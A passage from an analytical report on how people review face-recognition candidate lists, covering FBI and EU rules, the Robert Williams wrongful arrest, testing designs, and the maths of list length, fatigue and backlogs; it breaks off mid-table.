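The FBI's own agents see much less of the list. The FACE Services unit runs searches for them, and its analysts compare the candidates with the probe by hand. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016) that these analysts pass on at most the top one or two photographs. Agents therefore cannot spot a mate that the analyst passed over.

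The FBI has tested its software at every list size it allows. As of January 2024, it was using an algorithm that DHS, DOJ and OSTP say was over 99% accurate in NIST's tests "for all candidate list sizes". If accuracy here means the share of searches that return a mate (another photo of the same person) when the database holds one, the figure applies even to a list of two. Extending the list to the maximum of 50 could then add at most one mate per 100 such searches, or one for every 4,800 extra faces. The longer list would probably add more mates in searches with grainy stills from security cameras. But the police force chooses the list length, so it can ask for 50 candidates with a good portrait and only two with a blurred still.

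The FBI also audits its users every three years. Auditors check that authorised people ran searches for authorised purposes and followed the security rules, so a force could pass even if its reviewers missed half of the true matches. Nine audits up to May 2019 found no misuse, according to the Congressional Research Service.

DHS, DOJ and OSTP also recommend that police reviewers look at the "top candidate results" before focusing on one person, but they don't ask reviewers to read the whole list. They advise police forces to set a minimum similarity score, override it only in emergencies, and consider whether showing reviewers the scores does more harm than good. The advice on minimum scores is hard to reconcile with the FBI's own system, which returns candidates for every search.

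Police forces don't have to follow these recommendations, and the Justice Department has since archived the report. A newer White House memorandum does bind federal agencies, and it gave them until about April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it (Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*). In January 2026, FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had not completed the required steps for any of the high-impact uses in its inventory.

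### Local police and passport offices

Like the FBI's rules, local rules treat a match as a lead. One example is the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy*, which governs searches by a state police intelligence unit. The Major Cities Chiefs Association's *FRT in Modern Policing* (2021) offers national guidance for city forces but doesn't expect every force to adopt all of its measures. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office that many agencies don't require training for people who use face recognition, and that few of those people have had any.

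Britain's Home Office is stricter about confirming matches, requiring at least two of its staff to agree before police receive the photograph. The Australian passport office, as White and colleagues described it in 2015, also had a specialist check each selection. Neither procedure includes a second check when the first reviewer finds no match.

### What the working group recommends

Much of the American guidance comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG). It has more than 50 members, made up of police and intelligence organisations and businesses, including companies that sell face recognition (Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*). FISWG has no power to make rules, but the FBI requires users of its database to follow FISWG's standards for comparing faces and take training that meets FISWG's guidelines.

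According to the Congressional Research Service, the basic training covers how to judge whether a photograph is good enough to use, how to word a conclusion, and how expectations can bias a comparison. It also covers a method called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The reviewer first studies the image to see what detail it offers, compares it with the other photograph, then weighs the similarities and differences to reach a conclusion. A second qualified person checks the result.

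ACE-V suits a pair of photographs better than a long list of candidates. If a full comparison took five minutes, a list of 50 would take more than four hours. In practice, a reviewer has to dismiss most candidates quickly and fully compare only a few, so a mate dismissed in the first pass never gets a full comparison.

FISWG has drafted a separate document on lessons from investigative searches. Gieselman, speaking in a personal capacity, presented its themes at a NIST conference in *Building a Better Examiner* (2022). The talk advised agencies to let operators change the number of candidates, and to test the whole workflow, including the examiners, with the agency's own photographs. An agency that tests badly can expect to miss identifications and to do a lot of work for the few it makes. Agencies also have to keep testing, because strangers' scores rise as the gallery grows.

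Gieselman wrote that "Human examiner fatigue does occur" and then gave advice on computer equipment, screen colours, software design and room lighting. Following this advice may well make the work less tiring, but Gieselman suggested no limit on how long a session should last or how many lists a person should review.

Guidance on second opinions has been inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on FISWG's definitions from 2019, wrote that facial review should involve verification by another reviewer. OSAC's 2022 standard makes this optional. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Documentation*, a draft from the same year, would require a report to include either the verifier's name and result or a disclaimer that nobody verified the comparison, so a defence lawyer could see whether a match rested on one person's judgement.

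OSAC also wants agencies to test people's natural ability to compare faces before hiring or training them for the work, to supervise their early cases, and to keep testing them afterwards. Its draft leaves the length of the supervised work to other documents. According to NIST, a standard specifically for training reviewers was still being developed in 2026. Reviewers also cannot get a certificate in facial identification from the International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic specialists.

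### Two people under European law

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, nobody may act on an identification from a *remote biometric identification* system until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Both reviewers must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

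The Act's preamble makes this requirement fairly easy to meet. One of the two people can be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry can be enough to record each verification. The word "separately" suggests that each person should reach an independent judgement, but the article doesn't require that the first person's answer be hidden from the second.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law exempts them because the rule would be disproportionate. This exception is large because governments do most of their face searching in these fields. It requires a law, but a country that finds the rule too burdensome for its police can pass one. A passport office looking for duplicate applications may fall outside the rule anyway, because applicants supply their own photographs and so arguably take an active part.

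The rule does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until technical standards were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind (Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They agreed on 2 December 2027 for biometrics and law enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

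Public authorities may have even longer to comply. Kennedys note that the high-risk systems these authorities use have until 2 August 2030, which matters mainly for systems already in service. The Commission's proposal changed the timing but not the substance of Articles 9 to 15, so it kept the two-person rule.

Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, which is a weaker duty than the original one (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Article 14 of the Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since students told to ignore a computer's labels still followed some of them.

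Even where the two-person rule applies, it covers only identifications. In the office with 10,000 lists and 25 mates, the reviewers treat a miss as 20 times as bad as a false selection, and they select 8 mates and 62 strangers. A second person would check those 70 lists, but nobody has to recheck the other 9,930, which include the 17 missed mates.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A state police examiner reviewed the results of a face search on a security camera image of the thief and picked Robert Williams, who was ninth on a list of 243 and had nothing to do with the theft.

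In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, a presentation on cases of this kind, the psychologist Fitzgerald (2026) describes the camera image as low quality and the matching photograph as one from an expired driving licence. Detroit police then showed a set of photographs to a security guard who had not witnessed the theft, and the guard picked Williams. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

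The examiner passed over eight people whom the software ranked as more similar to the thief before choosing Williams. The length of the list still mattered, because a list of eight would have left Williams out, while the FBI's default of 20 would have included him. If the database had no photograph of the thief, choosing any of the 243 faces would have been a mistake.

Fitzgerald does not say how long the examiner spent on the list or how many other lists they had reviewed that day, and nothing in the account points to fatigue. A poor image and a very long list could also have misled a well-rested examiner.

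The guard's identification looked like separate evidence but added very little. Fitzgerald argues that this problem goes beyond one careless choice of witness. A face search finds people who look like the culprit, so if it finds an innocent man, even a real eyewitness may well pick him because of the resemblance, as students sometimes did in the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues. Other kinds of evidence don't fail in this way. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, but there was no reason to expect him to look like the man who had left the print.

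Detroit has since changed its rules. The 2023 version of its police directive on face recognition, which Fitzgerald summarises, restricts searches to serious crimes and bans low-quality images. Officers may not arrest someone based only on a face search and an eyewitness, and they must disclose when the matching photograph was taken. FISWG took a similar position on eyewitnesses in a draft that was open for comment until May 2026. The draft would also require every lead to carry a warning that it is not a positive identification.

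Williams sued, and the June 2024 settlement of *Williams v. City of Detroit* put several of these limits under a federal court's supervision for four years. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest people solely on a face search, or on a photo lineup that came straight from one. Officers can put someone found by face search into a lineup only if other evidence links that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit cases back to 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

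These reforms are substantial and might well have kept Williams out of jail, but they mostly govern what Detroit's officers do with a name once they have it. The examiner who chose Williams worked for the state, which was not part of the settlement. The ban on poor images would have helped that examiner most, because it would have stopped the search before there was a list to review.

### Fatigue, rewards and list length

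None of this guidance sets a maximum number of lists or hours. There is little evidence on which to base one, and NIST's *Human Factors in Facial Image Comparison* includes effective case management among the subjects that still need research. The IAI recommends a minimum instead, with skilled practitioners spending at least half of their full-time duties on facial identification. This should help them keep their skills, but it doesn't break up a long day of comparing faces.

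A simple daily cap on comparisons might be a mistake. Fitzgerald reports figures from Heyer and colleagues for 99 professional reviewers, grouped by how many comparisons they did a day.

| Group | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Novices | 19% |
| Reviewers, 1–10 a day | 24% |
| Reviewers, 11–50 a day | 18% |
| Reviewers, 51 or more a day | 10% |

The busiest reviewers made the fewest errors. Employers may have given the most work to their best reviewers, or practice may have made the busiest ones better, though length of service did not predict accuracy among passport staff. The figures don't measure those reviewers' accuracy at the end of a busy day. Still, an office that capped everyone at 50 comparisons would reduce the work of its most accurate reviewers, and it would need some evidence that accuracy declines late in a shift to justify the cap.

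The federal advice to set a minimum score would shorten some candidate lists, and the FBI's limit of 50 would have ruled out the list in the Williams case. Neither includes guidance on how to weigh finding an extra mate against reviewing the extra faces. Official tests don't resolve this trade-off either. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm for police searches in October 2025 and measured how often the mate appeared among the candidates (NPL (2025)), which does not show how likely a reviewer is to recognise that mate at rank 1 or rank 40.

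The rules don't address reviewers' incentives directly, but they create some. Having to document a selection and get a colleague to confirm it gives reviewers another reason to answer "no match". The warning that a match is only a lead could have the opposite effect if reviewers select doubtful candidates because they expect a detective to check them. In Detroit, the detective checked the match by asking a guard who hadn't seen the crime.

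One published procedure requires more of the second reviewer. The World Economic Forum's *Facial Recognition* is a framework for police investigations, written with the Dutch police, INTERPOL and a United Nations crime institute. In its workflow, a second expert receives the probe, repeats the search from the start and reviews the results afresh. IDEMIA's *Use of FRT* (2025) reproduces this workflow. Because the second expert starts with the probe and a full list, they can find a mate that the first reviewer missed. To get that benefit, an agency would have to repeat the search even when the first reviewer found nobody, so a passport office would have to review nearly every list twice.

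## How can the person and the algorithm be tested as one system?

Gieselman advised agencies to test the whole workflow, including the examiners, but there is no agreed way to do it. NIST tests algorithms, while psychologists test people, usually with different photographs and software. An agency that wants to know how often it finds the person it is searching for has to combine the two kinds of results itself.

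### What the benchmarks leave out

NIST's 2019 report evaluates the software only until it returns a candidate list. It puts "human recognition accuracy as used in forensic applications" outside its scope, although it says that reviewers make errors. Testing human review as well would be impractical because the report covers 203 algorithms, and reviewing the main set of 154,549 mated searches for each one would mean checking about 31 million lists.

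The workload model from NIST's 2010 trial leaves out reviewers' errors too, and that part of the report by Grother and colleagues doesn't call for studying examiners and algorithms together. Its only remark on fatigue and boredom cites a 2009 talk about fingerprint work at the US Department of Homeland Security.

In a later NIST report, *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) tested searches of surveillance video and wrote that the error rates of the "hybrid machine-human system must be understood and planned for". They also named boredom and lack of reward as problems for reviewers when hits are rare, but they did not measure reviewers' errors.

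According to Edakoth and colleagues, the international standards for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, focus on the accuracy of algorithms. One part covers attendants and other staff who operate a system, but none covers human review. FISWG's guidelines define the reviewer's role, but they treat review as independent of the algorithm and set out procedures rather than ways to measure how well the whole system performs.

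### How the work is divided

Edakoth and colleagues draw on Howard and others' framework for describing teams of people and algorithms. The framework divides an identity check into five parts (capturing the photograph, processing it, storing the data, comparing faces and making the decision) and gives each part its own level of automation. In candidate list review, software does the first comparison and a person makes the decision.

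How to test the person and the algorithm as one system depends on how their work is combined. In fusion, the work is *pooled*, so researchers can test the person and the algorithm separately, as long as both judge the same pairs of faces. Separate tests don't work for list review, which is *sequential*, because the algorithm's output determines which faces the reviewer sees.

Some police work is *reciprocal*, meaning that it passes back and forth between the operator and the algorithm. For example, an operator who gets a poor list may crop the photograph and search again. A test that gives reviewers finished lists would not measure what they gain or lose by doing this.

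### Two rates for one system

The earlier estimate for the passport reviewers multiplied the share of mates that the algorithm returns by the share of those that reviewers select. The second factor is an average over all the places where the mate can appear, so it's safer to write the system's success rate, S, as a sum by rank:

S = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_L s_L

Here L is the length of the list, p₁ is the share of mated searches in which the algorithm puts the mate first, and s₁ is the share of those mates that reviewers select. The other terms are defined the same way for each lower rank.

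Suppose that reviewers of 50-face lists select 70% of mates at rank 1 and 30% of those at lower ranks. NIST's best algorithm of 2010 put 92% of mates at rank 1 and another 5% at ranks 2 to 50, so the reviewers and algorithm together would succeed in about 66% of mated searches. If researchers tested the same reviewers on lists with the mates spread evenly over all 50 ranks, the reviewers would select only 31% of them. Multiplying that by the 97% of mates that the algorithm lists would give a success rate of 30%, less than half the true figure.

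The mates also have to come from real searches. A researcher who moves an easy photograph down to rank 40 will overestimate how often reviewers find mates at that rank.

Non-mated searches need a separate measure, the *system false-selection rate*, which is the share that end with the reviewer selecting anybody. With no threshold, it equals the reviewer's own false-selection rate. With a threshold, it is the share of non-mated searches that return any candidate, multiplied by the share of those lists on which the reviewer picks someone. If one non-mated search in 1,000 returns a candidate and reviewers pick someone on a quarter of those lists, the system makes a false selection in one non-mated search in 4,000.

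When a mated search fails, researchers should record whether the algorithm left the mate off the list, the reviewer picked nobody, or the reviewer picked the wrong person. A better algorithm would list the mate more often but might not reduce the reviewer's errors.

A single percentage for all searches is misleading because it depends on how many of them are mated. The choice of denominator can be just as misleading. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), a report on a workshop of researchers, police and government staff, describes two evaluations of the Metropolitan Police's use of live face recognition in London. The police divided the errors by the number of people the cameras scanned and reported a false positive rate of 0.1%. The University of Essex divided them by the number of people the software flagged and reported 80%. The same thing could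 happen in a passport office. In the earlier example, where reviewers selected 8 mates and 62 strangers, the 62 false selections are 0.6% of the non-mated lists and 89% of the selections.

The Essex evaluation also shows how easily researchers can mistake an algorithm's result for that of the whole system. Police officers dismissed 16 of 42 matches as not credible, and the researchers recorded those as errors of the technology. If the officers dismissed them by comparing the faces, the officers and the algorithm together got them right. Neither evaluation counted misses, because the researchers did not control who walked past the cameras or who was on the watchlist.

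### Lists from the same algorithm

An agency can't use a test with a different algorithm to determine its reviewers' success rate. If lists differ as much as the pairs that Edakoth and colleagues tested, the algorithm with the best benchmark score may not find the most people.

To compare two algorithms fairly, an agency could run the same probes through both, against the same gallery. Each reviewer would see half of the probes with one algorithm's lists and half with the other's, and never the same probe twice. If the agency uses a threshold, it would have to choose one for each algorithm so that both return candidates in the same share of non-mated searches, because each developer's scores have their own scale. Edakoth and colleagues did something similar when they sorted pairs by false match rate.

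The agency would need to repeat the test after a software update and as the gallery grows.

### What each discipline adds

Experiments can show what causes a difference in results, which is hard to do by comparing real offices. Offices that use long candidate lists also have different photographs, staff and workloads from offices that use short ones. In an experiment, researchers assign list length, prevalence and the order of candidates themselves, so they can tell which of these matters. But experiments are less realistic. White and colleagues point out in a workshop report that face identification experiments usually remove the context in which people work. For example, a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already flagged a case has good reason to expect a match, and most experiments leave that out.

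Specialists in human factors study the job as people do it, including the phone calls, slow computers and last hour of a shift. The screen could matter too. Grother and colleagues noted in 2017 that no standard existed for displaying photographs to reviewers, and they wanted one to cover resolution, colour, magnification and how to show two photographs for comparison. Without a standard, two offices with the same algorithm and equally good reviewers might get different results because one shows the faces larger.

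Operations researchers would measure how often lists arrive, how long each takes to review and what happens when they pile up. Suppose that lists reach one reviewer at random moments, 50 an hour on average, and that each takes about a minute to review. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a list's arrival to its answer is six minutes. If longer lists add 10% to the review time, that average rises to 13 minutes. If they add 20%, the reviewer can't keep up and the backlog grows without limit. A growing backlog puts the reviewer under time pressure, an effect that a laboratory test would miss if it handed out one list after another.

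Few people have all of these skills. White and colleagues' workshop proposed a new job, the *face identification system analyst*, for someone who would design the tests, analyse the results from both people and algorithms, and adjust the system. Alternatively, a manager could bring together specialists in each field.

### A study on full shifts

A study could cover long lists, rare mates and whole working days. Working reviewers would examine lists for seven hours a day, on their usual screens and with their usual breaks. Each reviewer would get lists of 8, 50 and 100 candidates on different days, in an order that varies from person to person. The lists would come from one current algorithm and a large gallery.

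Each reviewer works at only one prevalence, because somebody who has spent a day finding mates on half of the lists will probably expect more the next morning. Half of the reviewers get a mate on half of their lists, and the rest get one on 2% of theirs. Within each group, some reviewers earn a flat wage and others can earn a bonus based on points, gaining 20 for each mate they select and losing one for each false selection. Those on the flat wage get a fixed extra payment equal to the average bonus, so that average pay is the same. Reviewers receive the bonus at the end of the study, because paying it after each list would tell them which answers were right.

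Researchers show every list equally often in each hour of the shift, so that the afternoon's lists are no harder than the morning's. They record the mate's rank, the hour, the reviewer's answer and the time spent on each face. They can then calculate the success rate by rank and hour and the false-selection rate by hour, and check whether the bonus improved sensitivity or only changed how readily reviewers selected a face. An eye tracker would show whether a reviewer who missed a mate had looked at it.

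Longer lists also make finds less frequent. At two seconds per face, a reviewer gets through almost 1,600 eight-face lists in seven hours, but only about 130 lists of 100 faces. If one list in 50 contains a mate, that is about 30 mates a day on short lists and two or three on long ones. If reviewers do worse on the long lists, the cause could be the length or the long wait between finds. To help separate these explanations, an extra group could review eight-face lists with a mate on only one in 600, so that they wait about as long between finds as people reviewing the long lists.

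### Why rare mates need so many trials

If an office reviews 10,000 lists and 25 of them contain a mate, its reviewers might find about half of the mates. With so few mates, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Nearly all the lists contain no mate, so the office could measure a false-selection rate of around 1% to within a fifth of a percentage point, which is far more precise than its estimate of misses.

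Detecting fatigue is harder still. Suppose that reviewers select 70% of mates in the first hour and 60% in the last. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many mates in each of the two hours:

n = 7.85 × [(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.4)] ÷ 0.1² ≈ 350

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, and 0.1 is the size of the drop. Dividing 350 by the prevalence gives the number of lists needed in each hour. At two seconds per face, the work would take this many reviewer-days:

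| Lists with a mate | Lists needed in each hour | Days with 8 candidates | Days with 50 candidates | Days with 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 700 | 3 | 19 | 39 |
| 1 in 50 | 17,500 | 78 | 490 | 970 |
| 1 in 400 | 140,000 | 620 | 3,900 | 7,800 |

With 50 reviewers in a group, each reviewer would need about 31 working days to complete all three list lengths in the one-in-50 condition. At one in 400, the estimated rate of passport fraud, each would need about 250 days, or more than a year at work, so the proposed study stops at one in 50. Comparing each reviewer's last hour with their own first hour might reduce these numbers somewhat, but looking for differences between ranks or pay schemes would increase them.

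The number of candidate lists needed for a test depends heavily on the kind of search. Grother and colleagues linked the share of mated searches in a criminal database to the reoffending rate, which is about 60% in the United States. At that rate, finding 350 mates would take fewer than 600 lists. For drug checks at a border, they suggested that the share could be below one in 10,000, which would mean more than 3.5 million lists.

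Measuring success at low ranks raises a similar problem. NEC-2, one of the best algorithms of 2018, put only 0.06% of mates at ranks 2 to 50, so researchers would need about 580,000 mated searches to get 350 such mates. They would have to run a large archive of searches, pick out those in which the mate ranked low, and include far more of them in the test than occur naturally. The formula for S corrects for the extra low-ranked mates by weighting each rank by how often the algorithm puts a mate there, but it can't correct for reviewers who notice that mates often turn up near the bottom and look harder there. Testing a smaller group of reviewers with the natural mix of ranks would show whether that happens.

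### Planting known matches in live work

An agency can test without waiting for real mates by planting lists with known answers in the daily queue, much as airports plant pictures of weapons in baggage scans. In their workshop report, White and colleagues call the airport method, *threat image projection*, a successful way to reduce misses of rare items and say airports use it regularly. But they give no figures for how many misses it prevents, so the airport example is better evidence that planting is practical than that it greatly improves accuracy.

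The workshop report says that forensic laboratories are also starting to use covert tests. The fingerprint study by Dror and Wertheim shows that researchers can test experts covertly.

For a face search, an office could take two photographs of the same person, put one in a test copy of the gallery and search with the other using its normal software. If the list of results included the matching photograph, the office would add the list to the review queue. After the reviewer answered, the software would mark the list as a test and remove it, so that no specialist wasted time on it and no real person came under suspicion. The reviewer would then find out if they had missed the match.

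A test that plants only lists containing the mate measures only the reviewer. To measure the whole system, the office would submit the photograph as an ordinary application and count a failure if the algorithm left the mate off the list. The workshop suggested that offices where this is too disruptive use a separate test system that works like the real one but uses images the administrators control. Staff would know they were taking a test, though, and might try harder than usual.

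Suppose an office plants one list containing a known mate for every 50 real lists. Over 10,000 real lists, this adds 2% to the reviewers' work and gives the office 200 known mates, enough to measure a success rate of about 50% to within 7 percentage points. If 20 reviewers each check 60 lists a day, the office would have 350 planted mates for each hour of the day after about five months. It could then detect the ten-point drop in success over a shift, which would otherwise take years.

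### How planted matches can mislead

Planting mates in the lists changes the reviewer behavior it is meant to measure. In this example, mates go from one list in 400 to about one in 45. Reviewers who know that tests are more common than real frauds have reason to select more people. In the earlier office, reviewers found 16 of 25 real mates and made 450 false selections. The best criterion would fall by 1.1 once mates were nine times as common. If reviewers lowered theirs by a fifth of that, roughly as Davis and colleagues' participants did, they would find 17 or 18 of the real mates and make about 700 false selections, sending about 250 more honest applicants to a specialist.

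The higher prevalence needn't make the measurement inaccurate if the office plants lists permanently, because reviewers then check real lists with the same expectations as planted ones. But an office that plants lists for only a month will probably overestimate how many mates its reviewers find the rest of the year.

The tests work only if reviewers can't recognise them. If the planted photographs have an unusual background, or the same volunteers keep appearing, reviewers can score well on the tests while still missing real fraudsters. Each photograph should appear only once to any reviewer, in the same format as a real application. The office can tell reviewers that some lists are tests and occasionally ask them to guess which. If they guess better than chance, the test scores no longer reliably show how well they review real applications.

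Photographs for the test can come from past fraud cases, but the office only knows about the cases somebody caught, and these may be easier than the ones it missed. Pairs of photographs from honest people who renewed their passports avoid that bias and can be just as many years apart. But those people weren't trying to hide who they were, so reviewers may find them easier to match than a fraudster who has changed his hair and grown a beard.

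## How long should the list be, and how should the work be organised?

Each extra face on a list takes time to check and gives the reviewer another chance to pick the wrong person. Beyond some rank, the chance of finding the mate is too small to justify the extra time and risk of error.

Operations researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. An object is in one of several boxes, each look takes effort, and a look can miss the object even in the right box. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds an "unsearchable" place where the object may be, and a penalty for stopping without finding it. In a face search, the boxes are the ranks on the list, and in a non-mated search the object is in the unsearchable place.

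### The chance that the next face is the mate

Let m be the share of searches that are mated. In a mated search, let P be the chance that the mate was at one of the ranks already read, and p the chance that it is at the next one. Let h be the chance that a reviewer who sees the mate recognises it. If the reviewer has selected nobody so far, then

chance that the next face is the mate = mp ÷ (1 − mhP)

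The numerator is the share of all searches in which the mate comes next. The denominator is the share of searches that get this far without a selection, which leaves out the share mhP that have already ended in a find.

In the 2010 trial by Grother and colleagues, the best algorithm put 97% of mates in the top 50 and 97.5% in the top 200. Suppose it runs 1,000 searches, half of them mated (m = 0.5), and reviewers recognise 70% of the mates they see (h = 0.7). By rank 50, they will have seen 485 mates and recognised about 340, leaving about 660 searches with nobody selected.

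| Where the mate is | Searches | Share of the 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the gallery | 500 | 76% |
| In the first 50, but overlooked | 145 | 22% |
| At ranks 51 to 200 | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| Below rank 200 | 12.5 | 2% |

Averaged over 150 ranks, those 2.5 mates give the next face about a one in 40,000 chance of being the mate. Allowing for rounding, the true average could be anywhere from one in 19,000 to one in 66,000. If the hit rate rises with the logarithm of rank, the chance falls from about one in 18,000 at rank 51 to about one in 73,000 at rank 200.

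The value of h is a reasonable guess. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which students had a hit rate of 74.5% on passport lists of four faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* puts error rates on pairs of faces at 20% in good conditions and 30–40% on difficult tasks. The Australian passport reviewers selected only about half of the mates on lists of eight. An office could measure its own h with planted matches.

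### What a find has to be worth

Reading the next face pays if

(chance that it is the mate) × h × (value of a find) > (labour for one face) + (expected cost of a false selection)

Suppose a reviewer costs $36 an hour and spends two seconds on each face, so labour costs two cents per face. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, and that each false selection costs $100 in specialists' time and delay to an innocent person. False selections then add ten cents per face, five times the labour cost. The table gives the minimum a find must be worth to justify reading each part of the list.

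| Ranks | Half of searches mated | One search in 400 mated |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | $70 | $20,000 |
| 11–50 | $540 | $160,000 |
| 51–200 | $6,800 | $2 million |

These prices are invented, but the gaps between the rows come from NIST's results. A find has to be worth about 100 times as much to justify ranks 51 to 200 as to justify ranks 2 to 10. It also has to be worth about 300 times as much in an office where one search in 400 is mated as in an office where half are, so no single list length can suit both.

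The rule is based only on the value of checking the next face, so it can make a reviewer stop too soon. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, proved that a searcher should never stop while the next look is worth its cost. But a searcher should sometimes continue even when it isn't. In Ross's example, an object worth 100 is in one of two boxes and each look costs 50. No plan of one or two looks makes a profit on average, but a plan of up to three makes a small one, because each failed look makes it more likely that the object is in the other box.

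A list in rank order avoids this trap on a first reading, because the chance of finding the mate falls with each face. On a shuffled list, the chance rises as the reviewer rejects faces. If half of the lists contain a mate, at a random position among eight faces, the first face is the mate once in 16 lists. After seven rejections, the eighth is the mate about once in 11. A reviewer who thinks the first face on a shuffled list is worth checking should therefore check all eight.

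### Looking again or looking further

When a reviewer has checked 50 faces without selecting one, the mate is more likely to be among those 50 (22%) than among the next 150 (0.4%). If a second look has the same 70% chance of success as the first, rechecking the 50 faces would find the mate in about 15% of these searches, compared with 0.27% for checking the next 150.

The general rule in *Discrete Sequential Search* (Black, 1965) is to look next where the chance of a find, divided by the effort of looking, is highest, given the looks that have already failed. A reviewer who applied this rule literally to the 2010 figures would look at the first candidate at least three times before looking at the second.

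Nobody should follow this advice, because it assumes that each look succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones, as Lidbetter (2025) states in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*. A reviewer who has just decided that two photographs show different people won't get an independent answer by looking at them again.

Experiments with other images show that some misses are chance lapses, while others tend to recur when the same person sees the same image again. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* had people search for letter Ts and showed each display twice. When both Ts in a display were easy to see, people missed a T both times on 4.8% of displays, about what independent lapses would produce. When one T was faint, they did so on 17.8%, well above what chance would explain. A mate in a ten-year-old photograph is probably similar to the faint T, so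 a reviewer who misses it once may well miss it again.

People can also miss targets because they answer too fast. In searches where targets were rare, Fleck (2007) found that people often realised they had seen a target but had already pressed the wrong key, and they fixed many of these errors when they could correct their last answer. The evidence for faces is mixed. Changing their minds did not help Papesh and Goldinger's participants, but judging twice did help people in the Adelaide research.

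A second look is less valuable when some mates are easy to recognise and others are hard. Suppose reviewers have a 95% chance of recognising the easy mates, which make up 60% of the total, and a 32.5% chance of recognising the hard ones. The average is still 70%, but most of the overlooked mates are now hard, so a second look recovers only 39% of the overlooked mates, instead of the 70% it would recover if all mates were equally hard to recognise. It would find the mate in 8% to 9% of the unresolved searches, still about 30 times as many as reading on to rank 200.

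A second look at the faces already read finds more mates per face than reading further down the list, even if it recovers only one in 250 of the overlooked mates, because so few mates are left further down. It can also be short, since about 98% of the overlooked mates are in the top ten if reviewers are equally good at every rank. The difference is even larger with NIST's 2018 results for NEC-2. After a reviewer rejects just the first face, there is a 23% chance that it was the mate, compared with a 0.05% chance that the mate is at ranks 2 to 50.

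This comparison leaves out false selections. Including them hardly changes the chance that the next face is the mate, but a reviewer may select a stranger first. A reviewer who wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 will select a stranger at ranks 51 to 200 in about 14% of the unresolved searches, which is about 50 wrong selections for every extra mate found. A second look at the top ten involves far fewer strangers, but they are the closest lookalikes on the list, and an office would have to measure how many of them reviewers accept the second time.

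### When reviewers tire

The calculations so far hold h at 70% all day. If h falls during a shift, bringing in a fresh reviewer becomes more worthwhile than having the same reviewer read further. The table again covers searches in which the reviewer selected nobody from the first 50 faces, and it assumes independent looks.

| Chance that the first reviewer recognises the mate | Mate overlooked in the first 50 | Faces read beyond rank 50 per extra mate | Mate found if the same reviewer looks again | Mate found if a fresh reviewer looks |
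|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22% | 57,000 | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 32% | 91,000 | 16% | 22% |
| 30% | 40% | 171,000 | 12% | 28% |

As reviewers tire, they miss more mates but also get worse at finding them on a second check, so the benefit of checking their own work again barely changes and eventually shrinks. If a fresh reviewer does the second check, they find more of the missed mates when the first reviewer performed worse.

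Long lists can also cause the decline. Suppose a reviewer works through 100 lists, and h falls by two percentage points for every 1,000 faces read. With lists of ten, the reviewer reads 1,000 faces, h averages 69%, and the reviewer finds 66% of the mates. With lists of 50, the reviewer reads 5,000 faces, h averages 65%, and the reviewer finds 63%. The longer lists contain more mates, but the reviewer recognises a smaller share of them. A decline of about 0.6 points per 1,000 faces is enough to cancel the benefit of lengthening the lists from 10 to 50 faces.

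Nobody has measured that rate on candidate lists, and h may not fall at all. If list reviewers accept more faces as the shift goes on, as people judging pairs did, the expected harm from false selections rises, and the rule again gives an earlier stopping point.

### How longer lists create a backlog

British police make around 25,000 searches a month of the national database of custody photographs, according to the Home Office, and officers must review the results by eye. At two seconds a face, reviewing 200 candidates for every search would take about 2,800 hours a month, while reviewing ten would take about 140.

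Averages like these don't show the delays. Suppose one reviewer receives 36 lists an hour at random times, an average of one every 100 seconds. Each list takes 20 seconds to open, study and record, plus two seconds for every face read. Half of the searches are mated, and the reviewer stops reading a list on recognising the mate.

Grother and colleagues' workload formula assumes that reviewers never miss a mate. Multiplying β (the share of searches that are mated) by h (the chance that a reviewer recognises the mate) allows for misses. If h is 70%, a reviewer looks at an average of about 34 faces in a list of 50, compared with 26 for a perfect reviewer, because a reviewer who overlooks the mate continues to the end of the list.

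In the queueing model used earlier, the average time from a list's arrival to its answer is the review time divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free.

| List length | Average review time | Share of time busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
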